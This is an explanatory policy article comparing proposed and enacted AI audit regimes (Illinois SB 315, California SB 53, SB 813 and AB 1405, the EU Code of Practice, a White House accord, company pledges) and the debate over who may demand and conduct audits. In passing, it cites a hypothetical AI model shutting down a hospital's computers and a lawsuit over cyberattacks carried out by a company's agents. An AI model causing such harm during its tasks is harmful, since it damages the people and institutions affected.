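| Instrument | Outside assessment? | Judged against | Access | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the result | Nearest level |
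|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | The Act and the company's own framework | All "reasonably necessary" materials | The company | The state and the public, with redactions | AAL-1, with room for AAL-2 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No annual audit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Others see the company's own reports | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Optional | Standards still to come | For the parties to agree | The company | The company | None |
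| California experts' proposal | Yes, if it becomes law | State standards | Unsettled | The company pays; the state might choose | Unsettled | AAL-1 or higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The company's own risk criteria | The model | The company | The EU's AI Office | About AAL-1 |
| White House accord | Promised | The company's intentions | Unspecified | The company, it seems | A board committee | No minimum |
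| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Promised | Unspecified | Similar to risk staff's | The company | The company; others with possible redactions | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |

Only the California proposal might stop the developer from choosing its own auditor. AAL-3 would go further, since the developer couldn't pay the auditor either.

### The dispute over who can insist on an audit

Nearly everyone in this debate, including the companies that signed the accord, now accepts some outside assessment. They disagree about whether anyone other than the company itself should be able to demand one, and about what a company should get in return for being assessed.

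#### Mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits point to the evaluators' weak position. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. If the law required audits, a company could still replace a strict auditor, but it would have to find another.

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says voluntary tests can be a performance to reassure the public. She told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

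Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that when a company commissions an assessment only because it has to, assessors may find it harder to win the support they need for deeper changes. A developer that invites METR in to find problems may answer more questions than one that only wants to meet an Illinois requirement.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Mandating an audit therefore doesn't make its tests valid.

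#### Licensed private verifiers

Others prefer licensed private verifiers, an approach promoted by Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of this scheme in 2023. Either way, government experts would not have to keep up with every new test.

The versions differ in how much power the verifier has. Scholl writes that Hadfield and Clark's version would let the verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's plan, the verifier could only withhold or withdraw certification. Doing so would lose it a paying client, so it might tolerate many small failures first.

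Fathom has an interest in the outcome. It sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, and also funds AVERI. Clark works for a company the verifiers would examine. Hadfield sat on Newsom's panel, which recommended both licences and mandatory testing, so in California the first two camps have moved closer.

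#### A shield in court

Scholl and others fear that a lenient audit would protect the company more than the public. An early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. The Legislature removed that presumption, and the final law makes an audit under the state's standards relevant to a case but not conclusive.

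Suppose the imaginary company's model shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The early version would have required the hospital to overcome the company's certificate first. Under the final version, the company can show the court its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor spent three weeks on an older version of the model. The judge or jury will need to understand the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 to weigh those arguments well.

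Nobody can use this provision yet because the state hasn't identified its standards. It therefore can't help OpenAI in the lawsuit that California's attorney general brought in November over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

Illinois offers no such trade, because the duties in its Act are in addition to those in other laws. The Act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations of it, so they would have to sue under other laws.

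#### Leaving it to the companies

The White House accord starts from the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It acknowledges that lawmakers may later want to make the four layers law. Until then, companies can change their controls as they learn, without waiting for a regulator to update a rule.

Some business groups oppose regulation of the auditors as well. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. She said the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, a group that advised lawmakers on these bills, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on.

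The Chamber is right about the missing standards, but the accord has the same gap. Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence means. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if companies had to hire accredited assessors, but the flaw she describes is plain from the accord's wording.

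#### Standards first, or audits first

California chose to write rules for auditors before requiring audits, and Virginia may do something similar. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licences for AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois set a date for the audits but left auditors to find suitable standards by then.

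Voluntary standards may go unused, as those for evaluators' working conditions sometimes do. If audits are mandatory but have no standards, auditors may settle on whatever the first few companies will accept, and later auditors would find it hard to ask for more.

On the present timetable, officials will spend most of 2027 deciding who may carry out an audit, and the first mandatory audits will follow in 2028. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit."
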